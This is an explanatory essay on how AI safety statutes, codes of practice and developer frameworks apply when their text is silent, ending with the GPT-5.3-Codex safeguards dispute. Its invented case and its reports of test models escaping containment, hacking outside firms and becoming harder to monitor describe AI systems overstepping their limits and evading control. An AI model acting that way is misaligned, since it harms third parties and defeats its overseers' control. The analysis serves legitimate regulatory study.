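# How far binding AI safety standards reach beyond explicit commitments, and how to apply them when they are silent

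## What a binding AI safety standard is, and how it can be silent

A binding AI safety standard is an enforceable text that sets safety obligations for companies that develop AI models. It may be a statute, a code of practice that a statute makes binding, or a document that a company wrote for itself and must follow by law. People write these texts before knowing which models will exist or how those models will be used, so some cases arise that no clause addresses.

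Suppose a company promises in a published framework to put safeguards against misuse in place before it "deploys" any model with advanced hacking ability. It trains such a model and starts testing it on its own servers, where no customer has access to it. It plans to build the safeguards in the last month before release. During one test, the model escapes its test environment, breaks into the network of a firm that supplies hospitals, and wipes the firm's order records. Did the company break its framework?

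The promise as written does not settle the question. The company's lawyers will answer no, because the duty starts at deployment and nobody had deployed the model. The supplier will answer that forty engineers were running the model on live servers, which is deployment in any sense that matters to the people it harmed. Someone else might agree with the lawyers that the model had not been deployed, but still doubt that the promise to guard against hacking was meant to exclude the months when the company understood the model least.

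Real texts usually settle more than the invented one does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, requires different safeguards at different levels of model capability. A model at the level labelled High for cybersecurity needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, regardless of any plans for release. Under those rules, a developer with a High model would owe security controls during the test but not yet the misuse safeguards. It would owe the misalignment safeguards only if forty engineers running tests counted as large-scale internal deployment, which the framework leaves open.

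### The parts of a standard

OpenAI's document is a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve describe protective measures for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. A framework on its own is a promise, but it becomes a binding standard where a law, such as California's SB 53, requires the developer to comply with it.

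Whoever writes them, these standards have a triggering condition, which identifies the models that call for care, and obligations that apply once a model meets it. The trigger can be a capability. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The trigger can also be a more easily measured proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. An obligation can require an action, such as tightening security, or prohibit one until a condition is met, such as releasing the model before a review. Every standard also specifies, openly or by assumption, who has the obligation, at what stage of a model's life it applies, and what type of risk it covers.

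Silence can fall on any of these five parts:

- Trigger: a company must reassess a model after a "material" change, and it retrains the model slightly every day. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the company can class each step as immaterial while the sum is large.
- Obligation: OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that its sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance.
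- Actor: an outside contractor runs the dangerous test on its own machines, and the framework binds only the developer.
- Stage: a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment, as Kwon and Casper note, never reaches a model that stays in-house.
- Type of risk: Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and OpenAI's three tracked categories do not, so a model that was very good at manipulating people would cross none of OpenAI's thresholds on that account.

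### Ambiguity, gap, deliberate exclusion, obsolescence

The invented framework has nothing explicit about testing. This could be for several reasons, and the right decision depends on which is true.

Wording is ambiguous when it addresses the case but supports more than one reading. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper observe that neither statute defines "extensively", so a reader cannot tell whether the test is how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how heavily the company relies on its output. A standard is silent only if it still gives no answer after proper interpretation, so ambiguity alone does not make it silent.

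A gap is a silence that the drafters did not intend, judged by the standard's own purpose. Suppose the drafters of the invented framework wanted to prevent harm from hacking but pictured only malicious customers causing it. Kwon and Casper think much AI regulation rests on similar assumptions taken from product law, namely that development comes before deployment, that the risk lies in outside use, and that duties begin when the product enters the market. A model that does damage during a test does not fit these assumptions.

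A deliberate exclusion is a case that the drafters considered and chose to leave unregulated. The EU AI Act, for example, expressly excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or goes into service. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for its own use. On the reading it proposes, testing before any internal use arguably falls outside the Act, while use by staff in their work could fall inside it, unless the company built the model solely for scientific research. The engineers in the invented case would then be outside the Act while they were only testing.

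A rule is obsolete when new capabilities have overtaken it, so that it still gives an answer, but one that suited weaker models. OpenAI has come close to conceding this about its own framework. In August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. By late September, it was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it was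 still working on the framework for this. The boundary between an obsolete rule and a gap is blurred, since a rule may fit its subject when drafted and miss half of it two years later. A workable test is to call the rule obsolete if its text, read plainly, covers the case badly, and to say there is a gap if the text does not cover the case at all.

The invented case comes out differently under each description. If "deploys" is ambiguous, the decision-maker has to choose the better-supported meaning. If that meaning includes use by the company's own engineers, the company has broken an explicit commitment, and no new duty is involved. If there is a gap, no fair reading of the word covers the test. The decision-maker then needs a default rule for cases where the text gives no answer (for example, that the conduct is permitted), or has to derive an answer from the standard's purpose, general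 principles, a similar case or other law. If the exclusion is deliberate, the company did not breach this standard, and the supplier must look to other law for a remedy. Anyone who "fills" the silence overrides the drafters' choice. If the rule is obsolete, the company may have done everything its framework required and still have left a serious danger in place. The problem is then the framework's adequacy (whether it suffices for the risk) rather than the company's adherence (whether it did what the framework requires), and it calls for a better rule more than for a finding of breach.

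### Who has to decide, and with what authority

When a standard is silent or unclear, the developer is the first to have to interpret it, usually in private and under time pressure. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A developer can act on its own reading of an unclear clause, but that reading does not bind anyone else. If the developer wrote the clause, it can often rewrite it.

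An evaluator is a person or body that judges whether a developer meets a standard, such as an auditor, a testing organisation or a regulator's expert. The contract or law that appoints evaluators usually gives them authority to make findings and report them, but not to create duties. Silence in a standard is especially awkward for them because a client or agency wants to know whether the developer complied, and in the invented case neither "yes" nor "no" is quite honest.

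Regulators can investigate and bring proceedings. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which models under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Regulators often learn that a standard is silent on something only after such an event. Models in testing produce almost none of the evidence that released models generate through user reports, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper add that the state laws give regulators quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data or an independent way to check the summaries.

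A court can decide what a text means, bind the parties to that reading, and order someone to act on it. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Courts normally cannot decline to decide a case because a text is incomplete, though they are the last to consider the text and know the least about the models.

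### Why AI standards are so often silent

One reason a standard can be silent is that AI changes quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI-specific risk management standards were developed when systems did one narrow task, and that rapid change has left no stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. Even a well-informed author's text goes out of date quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the capabilities of frontier models as "rapidly accelerating". The ways models are used change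 too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release; for GPT-4, Pistillo notes, the period was six months. During that time, staff may work with versions that have fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's code and servers than any customer will get, and a rule that applies only from release does not cover this use.

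The other reason is that many of these texts come from the parties they bind. Even when a public body is involved, it tends to leave much of the content to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework but lets it choose the thresholds, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, it added that the *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Such a company decides which of its practices to put into the document that regulators will read, and it has an obvious interest in leaving itself room. But that interest doesn't explain every silence. Methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature,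 as Ziosi and colleagues report, so even a well-intentioned developer would leave gaps. Legislators also left the word "extensively" undefined in two statutes.

### Two questions in one case

People who argue about a case like the invented one are often arguing about two questions at once. The first is whether a developer's obligations should cover only what it has accepted in words, or also whatever the purpose of the text or a general duty such as reasonable care would require. That question is for legislators, companies drafting frameworks, and their critics. The second is what an evaluator, regulator or court should do when a harm has already happened, the text does not mention it, and it is too late to redraft the sentence about deployment.

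Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone may believe that developers should have to provide safeguards during testing and still conclude that this company breached nothing, because its framework plainly covered only released models. Someone else may hold that developers owe only what they have expressly promised and still find a breach, because the best reading of "deploys" includes use by the company's own engineers. An evaluator who confuses the two questions can fail a company under a rule it never had, or treat the framework's silence as permission without any argument for doing so.

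## Listing what binds a developer

An evaluator should start by listing every text that bound the developer when the disputed event happened. The list should record who wrote each text, which version was in force, which developers and models it covers, and what gives it legal force. The source of legal force matters most when a text is silent, because it shows where to look next.

Whether a company's safety framework is enforceable can depend on the model it covers. Suppose the company in the invented case used 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train its model. It would have duties in Europe, because the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to its most heavily regulated class. In California, its framework would be an ordinary public promise, because SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the training run had been three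 times as large and the company had earned more than $500 million the year before, California's attorney general could have enforced the framework.

### A statute that binds a developer to its own text

The core of SB 53, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The words "comply with" are the basis of the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

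The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Four concern its models: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow from an assessment, the review before a model's deployment or extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. Four concern the company: its use of third-party assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), its response to critical safety incidents, and its internal governance. The other two are when the developer updates the framework and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice.

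All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. The definition covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the risk arises in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. Wiping one supplier's order records might well not meet that definition.

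Section 22757.15 of the same code sets the penalties. A large developer is liable if it makes a forbidden statement or fails to publish or send a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

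The consequences of an omission depend on what the framework leaves out. If it doesn't cover internal use at all, the developer has breached the statute, which makes that topic mandatory. The attorney general could seek a penalty for that without showing that the company broke any promise in its framework.

A framework with one vague paragraph on internal use is much harder to challenge. The developer has to describe its approach, but section 22757.12 doesn't specify how detailed the description must be or how safe the approach must be. If the paragraph doesn't mention cutting test machines off from the internet, the developer has no duty under SB 53 to cut them off. A model could then escape through an open connection and cause harm without the developer breaching either the framework or the statutory duty to have one. An evaluator could call the framework inadequate, but couldn't say the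 developer had failed to follow it.

Some topics fall between these cases. On third-party assessment, for example, a company might write that it uses no third parties. That could count as a complete description of its approach, but the topic in the statute is "using third parties" to assess risk, which arguably presupposes that the company uses some. The choice between these readings matters a lot because, on the second, the list of topics contains a few substantive requirements.

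In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared that it intended more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which should be proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This statement carries no penalty, and an attorney general could not sue under SB 53 for lack of due care alone, but it is useful evidence against reading a framework's silence as the Legislature's approval of whatever it leaves out.

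Section 22757.12 also bans some false or misleading statements, and this can cover conduct that the framework does not mention. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. If the company in the invented case had assured the public that its test models could not reach the internet, that assurance could be unlawful even though the framework contained no such promise.

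An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeated an assurance without checking it would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The exception covers only statements, so a company that departs from its framework in good faith has still failed to comply with it.

A developer can change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the text at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version with a justification. The section does not prohibit changes that weaken a safeguard, or require the justification to be a good one. For up to 30 days after a change, staff may be working from a new text while the public reads the old one, and the section does not specify which version evaluators should hold the developer to. It is probably best read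 as binding the developer to the published version until the new one is published, because otherwise a company accused of a breach could defend itself by citing an amendment that nobody outside had seen.

New York's law follows the same design. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as rewritten in 2026, repeats California's finding about due care almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the rewrite adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a repeat violation is therefore three times California's.

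When a standard is silent, the more important difference is that New York lets a regulator add to the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and grants rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. To keep its law current, California relies mainly on annual recommendations from its Department of Technology to the legislature. If frameworks are silent on a recurring danger, New York may be able to issue a regulation, while California would more likely need a new statute.

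### A statutory duty, and a code as one way to meet it

In the EU, a developer has safety duties even if it has written or signed nothing. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

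Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

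These are broad duties, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to spell them out. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in a process run by the AI Office. A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to writing and following a safety framework, so there are three layers: the Act, the Code and the company's own framework. The Act or the Code may cover something that the framework leaves out. For example, OpenAI's framework does not track harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

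Signing the Code mostly changes how a developer proves compliance. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Article 101 requires it to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, but the fine is for infringing the Act. A signatory that departs from the Code but satisfies Article 55 by other means therefore has not broken the law, though it has lost its easiest way to prove compliance.

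A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but has a harder time showing that it meets them. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and they warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Meta was in this position after it refused to sign in July 2025. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the AI Office as expecting providers to sign the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". Non-signatories are legally required to comply with the Act and not with the chapters, but in practice the Code has become the standard for judging their compliance.

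Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act attach a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards, but only let providers "rely on" a code. The Act therefore does not support some commentators' claim that signing the Code gives a developer this presumption. Under the presumption, the regulator has to show that the developer does not comply. A signatory to the Code has only good evidence of compliance, which the Commission may find insufficient. Even a harmonised standard carries the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations", so a developer could not use it to defend conduct on which the standard is silent.

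The Code describes itself as a guide to demonstrating compliance and states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. Adherence could hardly be conclusive, because the experts who drafted the Code had no power to narrow a duty that the EU's legislature had imposed. The Commission applies Article 55, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what it requires. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also covers risks that nobody had identified in July 2025, so a signatory could follow every measure in the Code and still leave such a risk unmitigated. The Code includes a clause on how to interpret it when it does not address a risk.

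### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect in August 2025, so the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still describes these talks as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, require mitigations, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

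The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because two articles had covered the requests by 26 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that day that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had confirmed that the Commission had used its powers that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests the same day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

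Reports also differ on how many companies received them. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the questions on copyright alone. According to Boursorama, the Commission gave more than 30 as the total. Virkkunen later broke the total down into about 10 companies asked about safety and about 20 asked about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly fit the Commission's total, so Euractiv probably reported the total as the copyright figure.

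The safety questions were about protecting the models from theft, giving outside evaluators access to them, and monitoring them after release. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The AI Office is thus starting to specify, company by company, what the Act's broad wording requires. Mätzler quotes the heading on the requests as "Simple request for information", but Euractiv explains that a recipient is legally obliged to answer, and that if it does not, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

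OpenAI and Anthropic have had more questions than the others because models from both companies broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

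Virkkunen's explanation for the second round shows how far enforcement depends on what developers know. She told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

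By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had made no finding of breach.

Any such case must address the Act's exclusion of research and testing before release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exclusion means the Act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the fault could instead lie in the companies' risk assessment during internal research, not in the tests themselves. Article 55 gives this some support, since the risks a provider must assess include those that stem from a model's development. The lawyers can reply that this duty does not restore what another article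 expressly excludes. Whichever side is right, listing what binds the companies is useful here because it puts the exclusion next to the duty before anyone asks whether they complied.

### Promises without legal force

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary, no statute backs it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

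An evaluator should still list a non-binding promise, marked as such, because other instruments can give it force. Most simply, a company covered by SB 53 that copies the promise into its safety framework must then comply with it. A company that falsely announces that it has appointed an external auditor may also breach California's ban on misleading statements. Breaking a promise later would not by itself make the original statement false if the company meant it at the time. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Six companies' agreement on external audits is some evidence of such a consensus, though a developer could answer that a political pledge is weak evidence of what companies do.

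The table below lists the instruments side by side. General law, such as the duty to take reasonable care, also belongs on every developer's list because it applies regardless of what these instruments cover.

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who enforces it | Minimum content | What its silence leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The developer | California's attorney general | Ten topics, with no required level of safety | A breach of the statute if a whole topic is missing. If only a measure is missing, no duty under SB 53 to take it, but the ban on misleading statements still applies |
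| Safety framework under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | New York's attorney general | Close to California's | Much the same as in California, unless the new state office makes a rule on the point |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | The EU's legislature | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Broad duties to evaluate, mitigate, report and secure | Room for the Commission to find that a measure was necessary although no text names it |
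| Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Nobody directly; the Commission enforces the Act and uses the Code as evidence | Detailed commitments, including four risks that every signatory must assess | The duties in Article 55, which apply to signatories and non-signatories alike |
| White House Accord | Signed by the president and six companies | Nobody in court | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No legal duty from the Accord itself; only other law can supply one |

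## Deciding whether the standard is really silent

Once an evaluator knows which texts bind a developer, the next task is to interpret the clause in dispute. Many apparent silences disappear at this stage because a definition or a neighbouring provision settles the case. Lawyers use much the same methods on statutes, contracts and regulations, and an evaluator can apply them in this order:

1. Ordinary meaning and definitions: what would an informed reader have taken the clause to mean on the date of the event, given any definitions in the text?
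2. Surrounding provisions: which meaning fits the rest of the text and leaves no other provision pointless?
3. Purpose: which meaning better serves the objective that the text states?
4. Drafting history and earlier versions: do drafts, change logs or explanations from the time show what the authors had in mind?

The evaluator then classifies the case. The standard covers it if one reading is clearly better than the others and gives an answer. The standard is ambiguous if more than one reading remains after all four steps. If the text doesn't address the case at all, the evaluator needs some evidence that the authors considered it and left it out before calling it a deliberate exclusion. Without that evidence, an omission that defeats the text's purpose is a gap.

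The words come first because the developer, the public and the regulator could all read them before anything went wrong. History comes last because outsiders may never have seen it, and the developer usually controls which records survive. Context, purpose and history can only help to choose between meanings the words allow. Even a strong purpose cannot make "before external deployment" mean "before training". An evaluator who thinks the safeguards should have come before training is proposing to fill a gap, and has to justify that separately.

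A standard's revision history can still settle whether an omission was deliberate. The three tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* do not include persuasion, and the change log shows that OpenAI left it out on purpose. OpenAI recorded there that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through other policies and investigations of misuse, and it explained in the main text that these risks did not meet its criteria. A dangerously persuasive model would therefore not in itself put OpenAI in breach.

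### When a list excludes what it leaves out

A reader can sometimes infer an exclusion from the text alone. If a hotel admits "dogs and cats", it probably does not admit goats. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*, from a Latin maxim that to express one thing is to exclude another. It works best if the drafters meant the list to be complete and had the missing item in mind. For example, OpenAI's table requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level for cybersecurity but not for biology and chemistry. The drafters presumably noticed the difference between the two entries, so a model that is High only in biology does not need those safeguards under that table.

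Leaving something off a list does not imply that it is excluded if the list only gives examples. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses, and it gives four examples. If OpenAI lent such a model to a contractor, the framework would still apply, even though none of the four examples mentions contractors. Words like "including" and "such as" usually mean that a list is not complete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* labels its list of security measures "non-exhaustive", so the absence of a measure is not evidence that OpenAI thought it unnecessary.

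These labels can also help the developer. The *Preparedness Framework* states that the examples in its safeguards appendix are not a definitive checklist, so an evaluator cannot find a breach merely because OpenAI skipped one.

The inference is also weak for anything the authors could not have foreseen. A list of attack methods from 2025 is poor evidence of what its authors would have wanted for a method first seen in 2026.

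### Interpreting Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU's Publications Office published on 28 October, is a worked exercise in interpretation. It examines Commitment 8, which covers how a provider divides the work of managing systemic risk among its people. Measure 8.1 requires providers to define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture. The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

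It uses three methods: literal interpretation (the ordinary meaning), systematic interpretation (the surrounding text and related law) and teleological interpretation (the purpose). These match the first three steps of the test above. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality (a duty should not demand more than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a provision should have some practical effect).

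To see how these methods combine, suppose a provider makes one executive the owner of its cyber risks and also has her provide assurance that they are managed well. On a literal reading, this looks acceptable, since someone holds each of the four responsibilities. On a systematic reading, it is doubtful, because Measure 8.3 requires providers to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people with these responsibilities take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk, and an executive who reviews her own work is badly placed to do so. On a teleological reading, assurance is probably listed separately so that someone else checks the owner's work. *Effet utile* supports this reading, because assurance would add little to ownership if owners could vouch for themselves.

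Proportionality means that a provider with thirty staff need not create an audit department. It could ask a board member or an outside reviewer to do the checking. The best conclusion is that Measure 8.1 covers the case and the executive cannot be the only source of assurance, even though its list of four responsibilities does not mention combining them.

The Commission's publication also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with implementation priorities and a checklist for Measure 8.1. An evaluator should keep this advice separate from the interpretation of the measures. Skipping a checklist item breaches Measure 8.1 only if the measure, properly interpreted, requires that item.

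### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), announced that OpenAI was treating a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks.

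The system card describes the safeguards against malicious users at length. For misalignment during internal use, OpenAI had a system that reviewed the model's activity after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report, the document in which it explains why its safeguards suffice, and added a note on why the framework did not require more. The dispute is over whether that note describes the framework correctly.

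| Text | Wording on misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025, safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| The same table, risks of High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
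| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant autonomy to be a condition.

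*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), the Midas Project's own account, says that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

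OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations measure something related to the capability in question. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

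### Applying the test to the dispute

The ordinary meaning favours the critics. The entry on safeguards sets two conditions, High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. The word "guidelines" in the column's heading softens the requirement a little, but the entry begins with "Require". OpenAI had also written in the system card that treating the launch as High activated "the associated safeguards", which weakens any argument that the duty never arose because it was treating the model as High only as a precaution.

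OpenAI's best argument comes from the surrounding provisions. The full heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should respond to a risk in the column beside it. That column describes two risks. The first is that attackers use the model to scale up their operations, which the safeguards against misuse address. The second is that the model gets around OpenAI's own controls, a risk OpenAI described as arising together with long-range autonomy. The framework's procedure for selecting safeguards also starts by identifying plausible ways harm could occur. If a model lacks the autonomy to get around OpenAI's controls, OpenAI can say that there is nothing for safeguards against the second risk to prevent.

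But the appendix on misalignment lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards suffice, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy evaluations. This claim would be almost pointless if, as OpenAI reads the standard, only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, because a model without it would already be exempt. Cybersecurity is also the only category in which the High level requires these safeguards, so the claim has no other obvious use.

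The framework's table of research categories, the capabilities OpenAI was still studying, partly supports both sides. For long-range autonomy, it lists a "potential response" of requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is also High in any tracked category. OpenAI had therefore already connected autonomy with misalignment safeguards in April 2025, and did not invent the connection later as an excuse. But OpenAI also wrote there that it would decide later how autonomy should affect safeguards for internal deployment. It would be odd if autonomy already determined whether safeguards were due while its role was still undecided.

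On the reading that best fits all these provisions, the safeguards were due, and OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy. This matters in practice when nobody can measure autonomy well. Weak tests then count against OpenAI, because it has to produce the evidence. They would favour OpenAI if autonomy were instead a condition of the duty, because there would be no duty until someone found the capability.

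The framework's purpose supports putting this burden on OpenAI. The company committed to start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. It also promised to treat a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model could do. It took this cautious approach to cyber capability, treating the model as High because it could not rule that level out. But for autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it accepted a lack of evidence as enough.

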